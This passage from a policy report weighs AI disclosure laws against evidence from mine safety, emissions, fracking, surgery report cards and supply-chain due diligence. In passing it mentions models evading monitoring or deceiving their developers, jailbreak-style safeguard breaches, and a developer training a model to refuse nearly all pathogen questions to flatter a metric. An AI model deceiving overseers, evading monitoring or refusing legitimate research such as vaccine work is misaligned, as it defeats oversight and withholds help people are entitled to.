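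For this to work with AI, state officials need information about dangers before a disaster, and legislators have to act on it. California's incident reports are a poor source of early warnings because most are due only after someone has been harmed. The confidential summaries of internal-use risks are more promising, but they may omit the test methods and detailed results that an official would need to set a safety threshold for biological weapons. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this kind of problem a "specification gap", meaning that the required disclosures fall short of what the law needs to achieve its goals. They studied disclosure of training data, but the idea also applies to these risk summaries.

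Disclosure can also delay stronger rules. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that lawmakers who have required disclosure may consider their work done and avoid the harder task of designing something better.

### What a safeguard is worth to the company

The $50 million safeguard in the earlier example halves a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster. Society should want it, but whether a developer wants it depends on what the developer itself would lose without it.

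Under a reporting duty alone, the developer can adopt the safeguard, admit that it has not, or falsely claim that it has. Suppose that admitting it would cost the developer $30 million in lost business. If it lies and gets caught, it pays a $1 million fine and loses $200 million in business.

| Choice | Expected cost with a 10% chance of getting caught | Expected cost with a 40% chance of getting caught |
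|---|---|---|
| Add the safeguard and report it | $50 million | $50 million |
| Skip it and admit this | $30 million | $30 million |
| Skip it and lie | 10% × $201 million = $20.1 million | 40% × $201 million = $80.4 million |

The developer lies when the state rarely catches liars, and tells the truth but still skips the safeguard when the state catches them more often. It would add the safeguard only if admitting that it had skipped it would cost more than $50 million, which depends on how customers, employees and others react. If its framework had promised the safeguard, openly skipping it could also bring a fine, but one violation would raise the total cost of the admission to only $31 million.

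The fine barely affects these decisions. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, it adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of lying. The maximum fine would have to exceed $100 million for lying to cost more than admitting the truth.

A developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue would take in $1 million in just under eight minutes. It could still be losing money, but a $1 million fine is unlikely to decide whether it spends $50 million on a safeguard.

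Under liability for harm, by contrast, a developer compares the cost of care with the damages it expects to pay, which are limited by its assets. A company with $8 billion in assets that causes a $500 billion disaster can pay only $8 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $492 billion. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

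The company's expected payment is therefore p × min(L, A), where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and A is the company's assets. The safeguard halves p, which under strict liability cuts the expected payment by 0.5 percent of the company's assets. Under negligence, the cut is 1 percent of assets, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The table assumes that a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care and that victims always sue and win.

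| Company's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $15 million, so it skips the safeguard | $30 million, so it skips the safeguard |
| $8 billion | $40 million, so it skips the safeguard | $80 million, so it adds the safeguard |
| $20 billion | $100 million, so it adds the safeguard | $200 million, so it adds the safeguard |

The middle row illustrates Shavell's finding that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Limited assets may not matter for smaller disasters, because a company with $8 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident in full.

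In practice, victims may not be able to prove that a model contributed to the harm. If only one in four could win, the safeguard would save the $8 billion company just $20 million under negligence, so the company would skip it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the chance of escaping a lawsuit and the inability to pay among the main factors in choosing between liability and regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds in a formal model that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability gives companies too little reason to be careful.

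Disclosure gives regulators some of the information they lack, and it could help insurers see how careful a developer is. In Shavell's model of strict liability, a risk-averse company with enough assets buys full insurance and takes the right amount of care if its insurer can observe its precautions. A company with too few assets buys no insurance, because much of the premium would cover losses it couldn't have paid itself.

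### Which routes work for rare, very large harms

Customers and investors are the least reliable route for disclosure to change safety practice on the harms these laws address, because they can't easily tell careful developers from careless ones. A careless restaurant makes people ill often enough for customers to notice, but catastrophes are too rare for this. A developer with a 1 percent annual chance of causing one has a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one, and a developer with half that risk has a 95 percent chance, so their records will usually look identical. Customers and investors would have to judge them by their documents, and a developer can earn the same reputation by writing well as by being careful.

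Disclosure also tends to change only some companies. Fung and colleagues recommend it only where such uneven results are acceptable, and point out that Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of requiring a label because lead could cause serious neurological damage in children. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 4.9 percent. If disclosure led four of them to cut their risk to 0.1 percent, the total would fall to 1.4 percent, and most of that would come from the one developer that did nothing. The gain could be much smaller for deliberate misuse, since a terrorist refused by four models can try the fifth.

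Disclosure can reduce risk before a disaster because managers and employees can respond to missing tests and broken promises, which are far more common than catastrophes. This works best at companies that have already made demanding promises. Competition between companies can spread cheap precautions, but it is as likely to weaken expensive ones.

For catastrophic risk, disclosure matters most when it prompts government action, because only the government can force an unwilling developer to improve. But government action is slow, and California has limited what officials can learn from incidents. If developers had to report every serious loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, legislators would have evidence while there was still time to use it.

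## What have disclosure mandates changed in other industries?

Disclosure laws have made several industries somewhat safer or cleaner. In the best studies, mine injuries, greenhouse gas emissions and water pollution from fracking fell by roughly 8 to 14 percent after companies had to publicize information about them. But confidential reporting of emissions had no measurable effect, and when two American states published death rates for heart surgery, the sickest patients did worse.

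Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies a law covered with the change over the same period at similar companies it did not cover. Suppose injuries fell by 20 percent at covered mines and by 8 percent at the others. Without the law, injuries at the covered mines would presumably have fallen to 92 percent of their earlier level. They fell to 80 percent, which is about 13 percent lower, so the law's estimated effect is a 13 percent reduction. The method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

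### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, must list their serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these owners must also file a notice within four business days.

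The rule revealed nothing new, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal inspectorate, had published citations on its website since 2000. But few people visited the site, and it was hard to tell there which parent company owned each mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines covered by the rule with about 23,500 whose owners file no such reports. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent relative to the other mines, and serious injuries per hour worked fell by 13 percent. But coal miners produced 7 percent less per hour, a loss the researchers equate to about 0.9 percent of revenue.

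Minor citations fell too, when they should have risen if inspectors had been downgrading serious violations to spare companies from having to publicize them. The injury figures count only deaths, permanent disabilities and absences of at least a week, which are hard to hide.

A bigger weakness is that public anger after the explosion could have pushed listed companies to improve even without the rule. The researchers found no difference in how the two groups had responded to an earlier mining disaster and the 2006 law that followed it, which applied to every mine. This makes public anger a less likely explanation, though the anger in 2010 may have been directed more at listed companies.

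Investors seem to have contributed to the change. A company's share price fell by about 2 percent on average after its first notice of an imminent danger, and by about 0.6 percent after later ones. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the inspectorate's website, share prices showed no detectable change. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that where a company publishes a fact can matter as much as whether it does. Lawmakers might therefore make frontier AI frameworks more effective by requiring listed developers to report violations in their financial filings.

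However, the mining study measured ordinary injuries. The United States had only five mining disasters between 2000 and 2014, far too few to show whether the rule made another disaster like Upper Big Branch less likely.

### Greenhouse gases

Since 2013, British listed companies have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

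The data are unusually good because independent verifiers had been checking each plant's emissions for the European Union's carbon market since before the mandate. A change in how companies counted therefore cannot easily explain the fall. As in mining, the plant-level figures were already public, and the new law required companies to add them up.

The main weakness is that the group has only 24 companies. The result also depends on how researchers set up the comparison. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14 to 18 percent. All the plants were already subject to a carbon price, so the study shows what disclosure added to an existing financial incentive. The researchers also could not rule out that companies moved some emissions outside Europe.

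*Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026), a review of the British research by a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, concludes that emissions fell, and that the studies suggest but don't prove that the mandates were the cause. The cuts lasted but look like a one-time gain, probably because companies took the cheapest options first. They were largely limited to the emissions that companies had to report. The studies offer no evidence of a fall in emissions from suppliers and customers, which are the largest source for most companies.

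One study in the review followed 139 companies and found few substantial cuts. Between 2014 and 2015, 72 percent of them changed their emissions by less than 10 percent. This does not necessarily contradict the other results, because an average reduction of 8 percent could consist mostly of changes that small. Witney also finds no good evidence for why companies acted, though investors, cost savings and comparison with competitors are all plausible explanations.

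The cause is clearer in an American program. Since 2010, thousands of large industrial facilities have had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first published the figures in January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had been disclosing emissions since 2004. After the EPA published the figures, the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to those of the Canadian facilities.

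Managers appear to have used the figures to see how they compared with similar facilities. Differences in emissions within each industry narrowed by 20 to 31 percent, and facilities that polluted more than their peers for the same output made larger cuts. The threat of regulation also seems to have contributed, since facilities in states whose senators had supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5 percent more than others. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

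The comparison with Canada is imperfect. Canadian facilities made up only a tenth of the sample, and natural gas, which produces less carbon dioxide than oil or coal, was becoming more plentiful in the United States. The study adjusts for regional gas prices, but that adjustment may not capture the whole effect. Facilities also certify their own reports, and the EPA had not penalized anyone under the program by the time the study came out.

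### When only the regulator could see the data

For two years, American facilities measured their emissions and reported or prepared to report them, but the public could not see the figures. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions until the figures were published.

This is weaker evidence than the result for publication. Nobody had measured most facilities' carbon dioxide before 2010, so the study estimates it from their carbon monoxide, and the estimates are rough enough to miss a modest fall. The lack of a clear response is more surprising because facilities knew that publication was coming, which should have given them a reason to start cutting emissions early.

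If AI developers behave as these facilities did, they will not become much safer just because the AI laws require them to send the state confidential incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. The benefit would have to come from what officials do with the information, such as investigating a company or proposing a new rule.

### Fracking and water quality

Fracking companies pump fluid into deep rock to crack it and release oil or gas, and their wells bring up large amounts of very salty wastewater. Between 2010 and 2015, many American states began requiring companies to disclose the location of each new well, its operator and the chemicals they injected. Companies could keep some chemicals secret as confidential business information.

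Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, examined more than 325,000 measurements of river and lake water from 16 states. They compared areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each state's disclosure rule took effect. Concentrations of salts associated with fracking fell by 9 to 14 percent, though bromide, one of the four salts, showed no reliable change.

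The companies did not supply the water measurements, so they could not have produced this result by misreporting. Being watched appears to have made them handle their wastewater more carefully, even though the rules did not require them to disclose what was in it. Spills became less common, and the rise in salt that usually follows the drilling of a new well shrank by 22 percent.

Local pressure explains much of the effect. Newspaper coverage, protests and volunteering for anti-fracking groups increased after the rules took effect, and salt levels fell further in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group. The main doubt about the study is that states might have chosen to act when public concern was already rising. The results held up when the researchers tested for this and for the effect of other wastewater rules.

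Fracking is the most encouraging case for supporters of AI disclosure. Federal regulation was light, companies could claim trade secrets, and people who sued over contaminated water usually struggled to prove which company was responsible. Frontier AI is similar in all three respects. But people who live beside a well have an obvious reason to organize against its operator, while the danger from an AI model is spread across everyone, so no town has a special reason to watch a particular developer.

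### The Toxics Release Inventory

The evidence is weaker for the best-known success of disclosure, the Toxics Release Inventory. A 1986 law created the inventory, which requires American industrial facilities to report the toxic chemicals they release. Reported releases fell sharply, and Tomar says the inventory is widely credited with the decline.

Bonetti and colleagues are more skeptical. Researchers have no data on releases from before the inventory began, so they cannot compare them with later releases. Some studied how share prices reacted to the first figures, and others tracked releases only after disclosure started. Neither approach can separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of other environmental rules or changes in industry.

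Facilities also report the figures themselves, and the law lets them estimate their releases instead of measuring them. A facility can therefore report a fall without polluting less, by switching to a more favorable estimation method. Some of the decline was probably real, but nobody can say with confidence how much of it disclosure caused.

California's count of critical safety incidents will have the same problem. If developers report ten incidents one year and five the next, their models may be safer, their monitoring may be worse, or their lawyers may be reading the definition more narrowly. There is also no count from before 2026 for comparison.

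### Heart surgery report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on how many patients died after heart bypass surgery. The states hoped to steer patients towards better hospitals and encourage the others to improve. They adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but a doctor examining a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

To illustrate the incentive this creates, suppose a surgeon has 90 fairly healthy patients, each with a 1 percent chance of dying in surgery, and 10 very sick patients, each with a 20 percent chance. The sick patients would each have a 30 percent chance of dying if they didn't have the operation.

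| | Operates on everyone | Refuses the 10 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in surgery | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Death rate on the report card, with no adjustment | 2.9% | 1% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.9 | 3.9 |

By refusing the sickest patients, the surgeon looks almost three times as safe while more people die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying elderly patients across the country who were at risk of needing heart surgery, whether or not they had it. Doctors and hospitals in the two states did become more selective about whom they treated, but patients also found more suitable hospitals. A larger share of sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, according to *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic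 Research. Overall, though, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. In a 2002 working paper, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have adapted later.

AI developers could respond to published test results in similar ways. Suppose a transparency report had to state how often a model answers dangerous questions about pathogens. A developer could improve this figure by training the model to refuse nearly every question about pathogens, but that would obstruct useful work such as vaccine research. It could also improve the figure by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use, where no transparency report is due, but the danger would remain inside the company.

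### What the successful mandates had in common

Downar and colleagues draw on a 2019 survey of corporate reporting that sets out when a disclosure mandate should change the activity it covers. The reporting standard must be precise and binding. The information must be new or easier to find, and it must matter to the value of the business. Managers must be able to improve the result and have a reason to do so. The successful cases suggest further conditions, which the table compares with the position of frontier AI under the American state laws.

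| | US mines | UK emissions | US emissions | Fracking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers could count | Citations and serious injuries | Tons of gas | Tons of gas | Salt in water | No agreed measure |
| Who produced the figures | Inspectors for citations, mine operators for injuries | Companies, checked by outside verifiers | Companies, with automatic checks by the EPA | Mostly public agencies | Developers |
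| Whose reaction mattered | Investors | Unknown | Legislators and similar facilities | Local press and campaigners | Unknown |
| Safety or pollution rules already in place | Frequent inspections, fines and closures | A carbon price | Few limits on greenhouse gases | Some water rules, light federal regulation | No general safety standard for models |

Frontier AI's biggest disadvantage here is that it has too few events to count. To detect a 13 percent fall reliably, researchers need roughly 800 events in each of the two groups they compare. Mines record that many injuries quickly. Five AI developers that each had a 1 percent annual chance of causing a catastrophe would take more than 15,000 years to cause 800, so researchers will never be able to tell from the number of catastrophes whether SB 53 worked.

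Regulators could instead count events that happen often enough to reveal a trend, such as testers breaking through a model's safeguards or a model evading monitoring while a company is using it internally. Developers would have to use the same definitions and tests, which none of the three state laws requires. A shared score would also give developers more reason to game it, as the surgeons did, so someone outside the company should probably choose the tests and change them regularly.

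Researchers also lack a comparison group. A study of the mining rule could use thousands of mines whose owners did not have to comply. SB 53 has covered all the leading American developers since it took effect, and the New York and Illinois laws add duties for the same companies. Researchers can compare each developer with its own past, but AI companies are changing quickly for many other reasons, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the laws, as it was with the Toxics Release Inventory.

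The similar facilities in the emissions study could also learn from each other because they burned the same fuels and reported in the same units. An AI developer may pick up good ideas from a competitor's framework, but it cannot easily tell how much more or less dangerous it is than average.

Like the American facilities, AI companies face the threat of stricter rules while Congress considers several safety bills. A federal law that blocked stricter state rules would remove part of that threat, unless Congress seemed ready to pass stricter rules of its own.

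Existing regulation helped in most of the successful cases, though fracking shows that disclosure can work with relatively little of it. The Mine Safety and Health Administration inspects every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. It imposed more than $152 million in fines in 2011 and can close dangerous mines. Congress only had to publicize the agency's findings more widely. The American AI laws, by contrast, require companies to publish facts that no inspector has collected.

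Illinois's annual audits will supply part of this from 2028. But publicity can also influence the people who do the checking. Christensen and colleagues cite research showing that restaurant inspectors became more likely to give scores just above the cutoff for a better grade once diners could see the grades. An auditor could be similarly tempted to go easy on a client that fears a public finding of noncompliance, especially if the client is paying for the audit.

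The successful mandates also covered harms that companies already knew how to reduce. A drilling company can prevent spills by handling wastewater more carefully, and a factory can use less fuel. Disclosure could lead AI developers to improve their security against theft or run more tests for weapons knowledge, but it is less likely to help with deception by a capable model, because developers do not yet know how to prevent it.

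## What happened when supply-chain law moved from reporting to due diligence?

The move from reporting to due diligence let courts and regulators judge whether a company's precautions against abuses in its supply chain were good enough. Paris judges have since made one company rewrite an inadequate plan and another compensate workers for a risk it overlooked. In Germany, the regulator found that most of the companies it checked had good systems for finding and handling abuses. There is much less evidence that workers are safer. Germany has scaled back enforcement, and the European Union has narrowed its law before applying it to anyone.

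Supply chains are the closest comparison for frontier AI because lawmakers tried both duties on the same problem. A clothing brand may buy from thousands of factories and farms, some of which may use forced labor or fire workers who join a union. The brand rarely does these things itself, but it chooses its suppliers and can pressure them.

### Statements in Britain and Australia

Section 54 of Britain's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* requires businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement each year about slavery in their operations and supply chains. The Act's official notes explain that a company need not take any particular action beyond preparing this statement. It can describe the steps it has taken or, in the Act's words, publish "a statement that the organisation has taken no such steps". A supermarket that suspected forced labor on a supplier's farm could therefore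 comply by stating that it had taken no steps.

If a company publishes no statement under the UK Modern Slavery Act, the government can seek a court injunction, and a company that ignores the injunction risks an unlimited fine. *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act*, a summary by the UN's crime office, quotes official guidance that leaves consumers, investors and campaign groups to put pressure on companies that do too little. In 2019, an independent review for the government estimated that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. Ministers sought no injunctions in the first five years. Hsin and Pietropaoli, in *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*, record the criticism that this light-touch approach achieved little of substance.

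Australia's Modern Slavery Act of 2018 requires more. Companies with at least A$100 million in revenue must describe their risks, what they did about them, and how they judge whether those actions worked. But as passed, the act had no fine for companies that failed to report. John McMillan, who reviewed it for the government in 2023, found no hard evidence that it had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. He recommended fines and a duty to have a due diligence system.

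Neither act shows how well an enforced reporting duty would work, because neither government punished companies that ignored the duty. Stricter enforcement would surely have led more companies to publish statements, but it might not have led more of them to act.

### Conflict minerals in Congo

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that also contains the mine safety rule, covers companies that file reports with the American securities regulator and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. These companies must ask whether the minerals came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighboring country. A company whose minerals may have come from there must investigate its supply chain and report what it did. Congress wanted to cut off money to armed groups that controlled or taxed mines, but it did not forbid anyone to buy from those mines.

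Companies did much of the required work but learned little from it. The US Government Accountability Office examined the first filings, from 2014, and found that 99 percent of companies had asked where their minerals came from and 94 percent reported doing due diligence. Yet 67 percent could not tell whether the minerals came from the region, and none could tell whether those minerals had financed armed groups.

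The law also seems to have hurt people it was meant to help. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared Congolese villages near the targeted mines with other villages. They estimated that the policy raised an infant's probability of dying by at least 143 percent, possibly because mothers could afford less health care. Congo's president also suspended mining in the eastern provinces for several months soon after Congress passed the law, so the reporting duty may not have caused the whole increase.

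A manufacturer could keep Congolese minerals out of its report by buying elsewhere, which was easier than tracing ore back to a particular mine. The heart surgeons who refused the sickest patients had a similar incentive. A due diligence duty can address this problem directly by setting rules for how a company deals with a bad supplier. Under the European Union's amended due diligence directive, a company should suspend a supplier only as a last resort, keep working with it toward a solution where possible, and resume buying once the problem is fixed.

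Companies may still find it cheaper to leave than to comply. *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, an iwd article from a business-funded German institute, reports that Germany's imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22 percent in 2023, the year its due diligence law took effect. This is weak evidence, because commodity prices had been unusually high in 2022 and the figure has no comparison group. But the concern is reasonable, given what happened in Congo.

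### French judges assess the plan

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must write, publish and effectively implement a plan. SB 53 similarly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the French law also requires the plan to contain reasonable measures suited to identifying risks and preventing serious harm. A French judge can therefore reject a plan even if the company has published it truthfully and followed it.

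La Poste, the postal operator, was the first company to lose on this ground. A trade union had sued it over undocumented workers in its subsidiaries, and in December 2023 the Paris Judicial Court ordered it to improve its plan. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French “duty of vigilance”* reports that the Paris Court of Appeal fully upheld this order in June 2025. According to the law firm Peters & Peters, La Poste had to rework its whistleblowing system after consulting unions, and improve its monitoring so that it could show its measures prevented the risks it had identified.

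The court did not fine La Poste, because the company had already begun to improve its plan. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *La Poste lawsuit*, the court also refused to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers, which the court considered a trade secret. The judges could therefore find the plan inadequate without requiring full public disclosure.

In a second case, which produced damages, the Paris Judicial Court held the French cosmetics group Yves Rocher liable on March 12, 2026. The group had owned a factory near Istanbul through a Turkish subsidiary. In 2018, 157 of the subsidiary's 379 employees joined a union within a few months, and the subsidiary then fired 132 workers, many of whom had taken part in the union campaign. *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, explains why the court held the parent company liable.

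The court treated vigilance as an obligation of conduct, so the firings alone did not prove a breach. The fault was in the plans for 2017 and 2018, which assessed risks from suppliers and subcontractors but left out the group's own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher replied that it had chosen to start with the parts of its business it controlled least. The court accepted that a company can set priorities, but only by a coherent method based on how serious and likely each harm is, and without leaving out a whole category that the law covers. It also held that Yves Rocher could not repair the fault by acting well later.

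Causation was harder to establish. Yves Rocher argued that local managers had fired the workers, and that a better plan would at most have improved the chance of preventing the firings. But the court found that the company had plenty of warning. Before it bought the subsidiary in 2012, auditors had noted that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, and international bodies had reported the same problem. After the firings, the group commissioned another audit, changed local management and negotiated a settlement. The court took this as evidence that the group could have intervened earlier.

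Bright and colleagues report substantial criticism of this reasoning, which comes close to presuming that inadequate diligence caused the harm. The criticism has some merit because a company that can settle a dispute might not have been able to prevent it, and using its later efforts against it might discourage other companies from helping. Still, the rule solves a problem for victims, who can rarely prove what a parent company would have done with a better plan.

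The awards were small. Of the 81 former employees who sued, 72 had already settled. The court awarded six of the others €8,000 each and the union €40,000, a total of €88,000 apart from symbolic awards to two campaign groups. The judgment came almost eight years after the first firings.

### Germany's regulator

The German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act took effect in 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must analyze risks to human rights and the environment, prevent and remedy harm, and run a complaints procedure. Unlike the French law, the act gives injured people no new claim for damages. A regulator, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), enforces it.

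BAFA carried out 851 checks on its own initiative in 2024 and concluded that most companies took the law extremely seriously and were implementing it well or very well. It opened 18 proceedings that could lead to fines and gave nine warnings, but imposed no fines, according to ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025). Many of the checks looked at whether a company had made someone responsible for managing risk and had an effective complaints procedure. A good result therefore reflected the company's procedures and did not establish that working conditions had improved. A smaller group of 39 checks responded to specific concerns, such as child labor in Pakistan's textile industry and land grabbing for Brazilian soybeans.

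Enforcement has since weakened. In September 2025, the economics ministry told BAFA to stop reviewing companies' reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. The government gave figures for what followed in an answer to opposition legislators (Deutscher Bundestag, *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, 2026).

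| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine risk-based checks opened | 308, against about 1,100 planned | None listed for January to May |
| Checks completed | 386 from January 1 to October 1 | 331 from October 1, 2025 to June 1, 2026 |
| Fine proceedings completed | 11 from January 1 to October 1 | 3 from October 1, 2025 to June 1, 2026 |

BAFA was mostly finishing old cases. It completed 164 routine checks between January and May 2026, finding a violation in 14 and ending 103 with official comments to the company. The number of comments raises some doubt about the claim that companies are doing very well, though some comments may have been minor.

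BAFA's supply-chain department had 101 posts, but only 40 people were working on the law. Another 43 had temporarily moved to other work, 19 of them to electric car subsidies. The government maintained that BAFA was fully meeting its legal obligations. *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an investigation by the German public broadcaster ZDF, cites an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff elsewhere.

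Comparing France and Germany is useful for anyone considering a duty of care without liability for harm. In Germany, a single ministry could weaken the duty without a vote in parliament by instructing the enforcement agency, BAFA. A French union or campaign group can sue whether or not the government supports the law, but lawsuits are slow and depend on people who can find a lawyer in Paris. BAFA could check hundreds of companies a year without waiting for a complaint.

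### Has Germany dropped the report and kept the duty?

Germany has dropped the report in practice, but by late August 2026 its parliament had not changed the law. The act required each company to publish a yearly report on its website and submit it to BAFA. BAFA switched off the online form for submitting reports on November 7, 2025, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). taz's *Pflichten für Unternehmen* reported in August that the government's bill to change the law had its first reading in January 2026 and had gone no further.

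The Deutscher Bundestag's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would change the heading of section 10 from "documentation and reporting duty" to "documentation duty". Companies would still have to keep records of their due diligence but would not have to publish them. The change would apply retroactively from the start of 2023, according to ADVANT Beiten.

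The bill would also limit fines to failures to prevent harm, remedy it or provide a complaints procedure. Failing to analyze risks would not itself lead to a fine, though it could cause one of the failures that would. French judges, by contrast, regard risk analysis as the basis for all the other due diligence duties.

Abolishing the report saves companies very little. The labor ministry estimated that the bill would save them about €4.1 million, or less than €3,000 for each of the roughly 1,500 companies, according to figures in Rödl & Partner (2025). In the Deutsches Aktieninstitut's *No German Sonderweg*, 17 business associations complained that companies would notice no relief because the due diligence and detailed record-keeping would remain, and they wanted the law suspended entirely.

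Germany is therefore moving toward a duty of care without a public report, while California requires only the report. The French cases suggest that Germany's approach would make it harder for outsiders to show that a company had breached its duty. Yves Rocher's published plans explicitly limited their analysis to suppliers and subcontractors, so the union could point to the gap in them. Without a published plan, the union would first have had to obtain the company's internal records.

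### What the EU removed

The European Union adopted its due diligence directive in 2024 and began cutting it back in 2025 through a package called Omnibus I. The Council gave final approval to the cuts on February 24, 2026, according to *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), published by EAPIL, an association of specialists in private international law.

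| | 2024 directive | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Liability for harm | A common EU rule | Left to each country's law |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Deleted |
| Regular review of due diligence | Every year | Every five years |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 26, 2029 |

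The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the new thresholds cut the number of companies covered by about 70 percent, to 2,907 by one research group's count. Germany's coalition plans to apply the thresholds without additions, which would leave only about 150 companies with a duty, a tenth of the original number, according to taz's *Reformpaket der Koalition*. According to a legal opinion for an alliance of campaign groups, that would be unlawful because the directive has a clause against weakening existing national protection. But the amending directive's preamble allows countries to adjust their laws to match the directive, including on scope.

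The liability rules were only partly removed. EU countries no longer have to make companies pay for harm caused by inadequate due diligence, but where national law does hold a company liable, victims must be able to get full compensation. *CSDDD after Omnibus I*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, calls the result a patchwork of 27 national laws.

The EU also stopped requiring countries to apply their own liability rules to harm abroad. The law of the place where the harm happened usually governs a claim, so a worker fired in Turkey would have to rely on Turkish law. The Yves Rocher court avoided this by treating the French duty as important enough to override foreign law. EU countries may still give their own liability rules the same priority.

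The remaining duty is also easier to meet. A company uses information it can reasonably get to identify which parts of its operations and supply chain are most likely to cause harm, then investigates only those in depth. If it does this properly and still misses an abuse, it has complied. A plan like Yves Rocher's, which ignored subsidiaries, should still fail because the first step expressly includes them.

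### Did due diligence become paperwork too?

There is clearer evidence that companies changed their procedures than that conditions improved for workers. Human rights groups told taz that some German companies had examined risks in their supply chains for the first time, and that others had agreed to talk to unions. The supermarket chain Aldi paid compensation to workers at a Costa Rican banana supplier who had complained about low wages and damage to their health. These cases are encouraging, but campaigners chose them, so they don't show how often the law helped.

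Critics of due diligence say companies learned to produce documents. Some campaigners think BAFA approves companies' explanations without checking them properly. Two groups that had complained about Ikea and Amazon discovered in September 2025 that BAFA had closed their case in November 2024. Between January and late June 2026, BAFA received 137 applications to act and finished examining only three such applications. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a study of the law's first two years for the German development charity Brot für die Welt, found hardly any effective remedy.

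Defenders of due diligence can reply that most of these failures are the regulator's fault. French judges have rejected documents that looked complete, and the La Poste ruling requires evidence that precautions work. Paperwork can also be useful, since a union can compare a company's plan with what happened, and the company cannot easily deny what it wrote. But judging whether a precaution works takes far more effort than checking whether it exists, so an overworked regulator will usually check only that it exists.

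### How AI differs from supply chains

A frontier AI developer can test its own model, so it has less excuse for not investigating than an electronics company, which often cannot get the information it needs to trace tantalum through a chain of smelters and traders. Supervision would also be easier because there are only a handful of frontier developers. A staff of 40 that struggles to supervise a thousand companies could study every major model release in some detail.

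Knowing what to look for is much harder in AI than in supply chains. Firing people for joining a union is widely accepted as wrong, and treaties define the violation. The Paris judges could use years of published reports about Turkey to decide that Yves Rocher should have foreseen the danger. If a model deceived its developer and caused a disaster, most of the warning signs would probably be in the developer's own test results. A court could not judge the developer's care without those results, so a duty of care for AI would depend on good records and disclosure even more than the French law does.

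A duty of care could also discourage developers from avoiding bad results by testing less. In the Yves Rocher ruling, the court held that failing to look for an obvious risk was itself the breach.

The European directive also tolerates mistakes that would be harder to accept in AI. It lets a company address the worst abuses first without penalizing it for those it cannot address at the same time. This makes sense for a retailer with thousands of suppliers, which can correct a missed problem the following year. A developer that missed a model's ability to help build a biological weapon might not have a chance to correct the mistake.

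## What have AI developers done under the disclosure laws so far?

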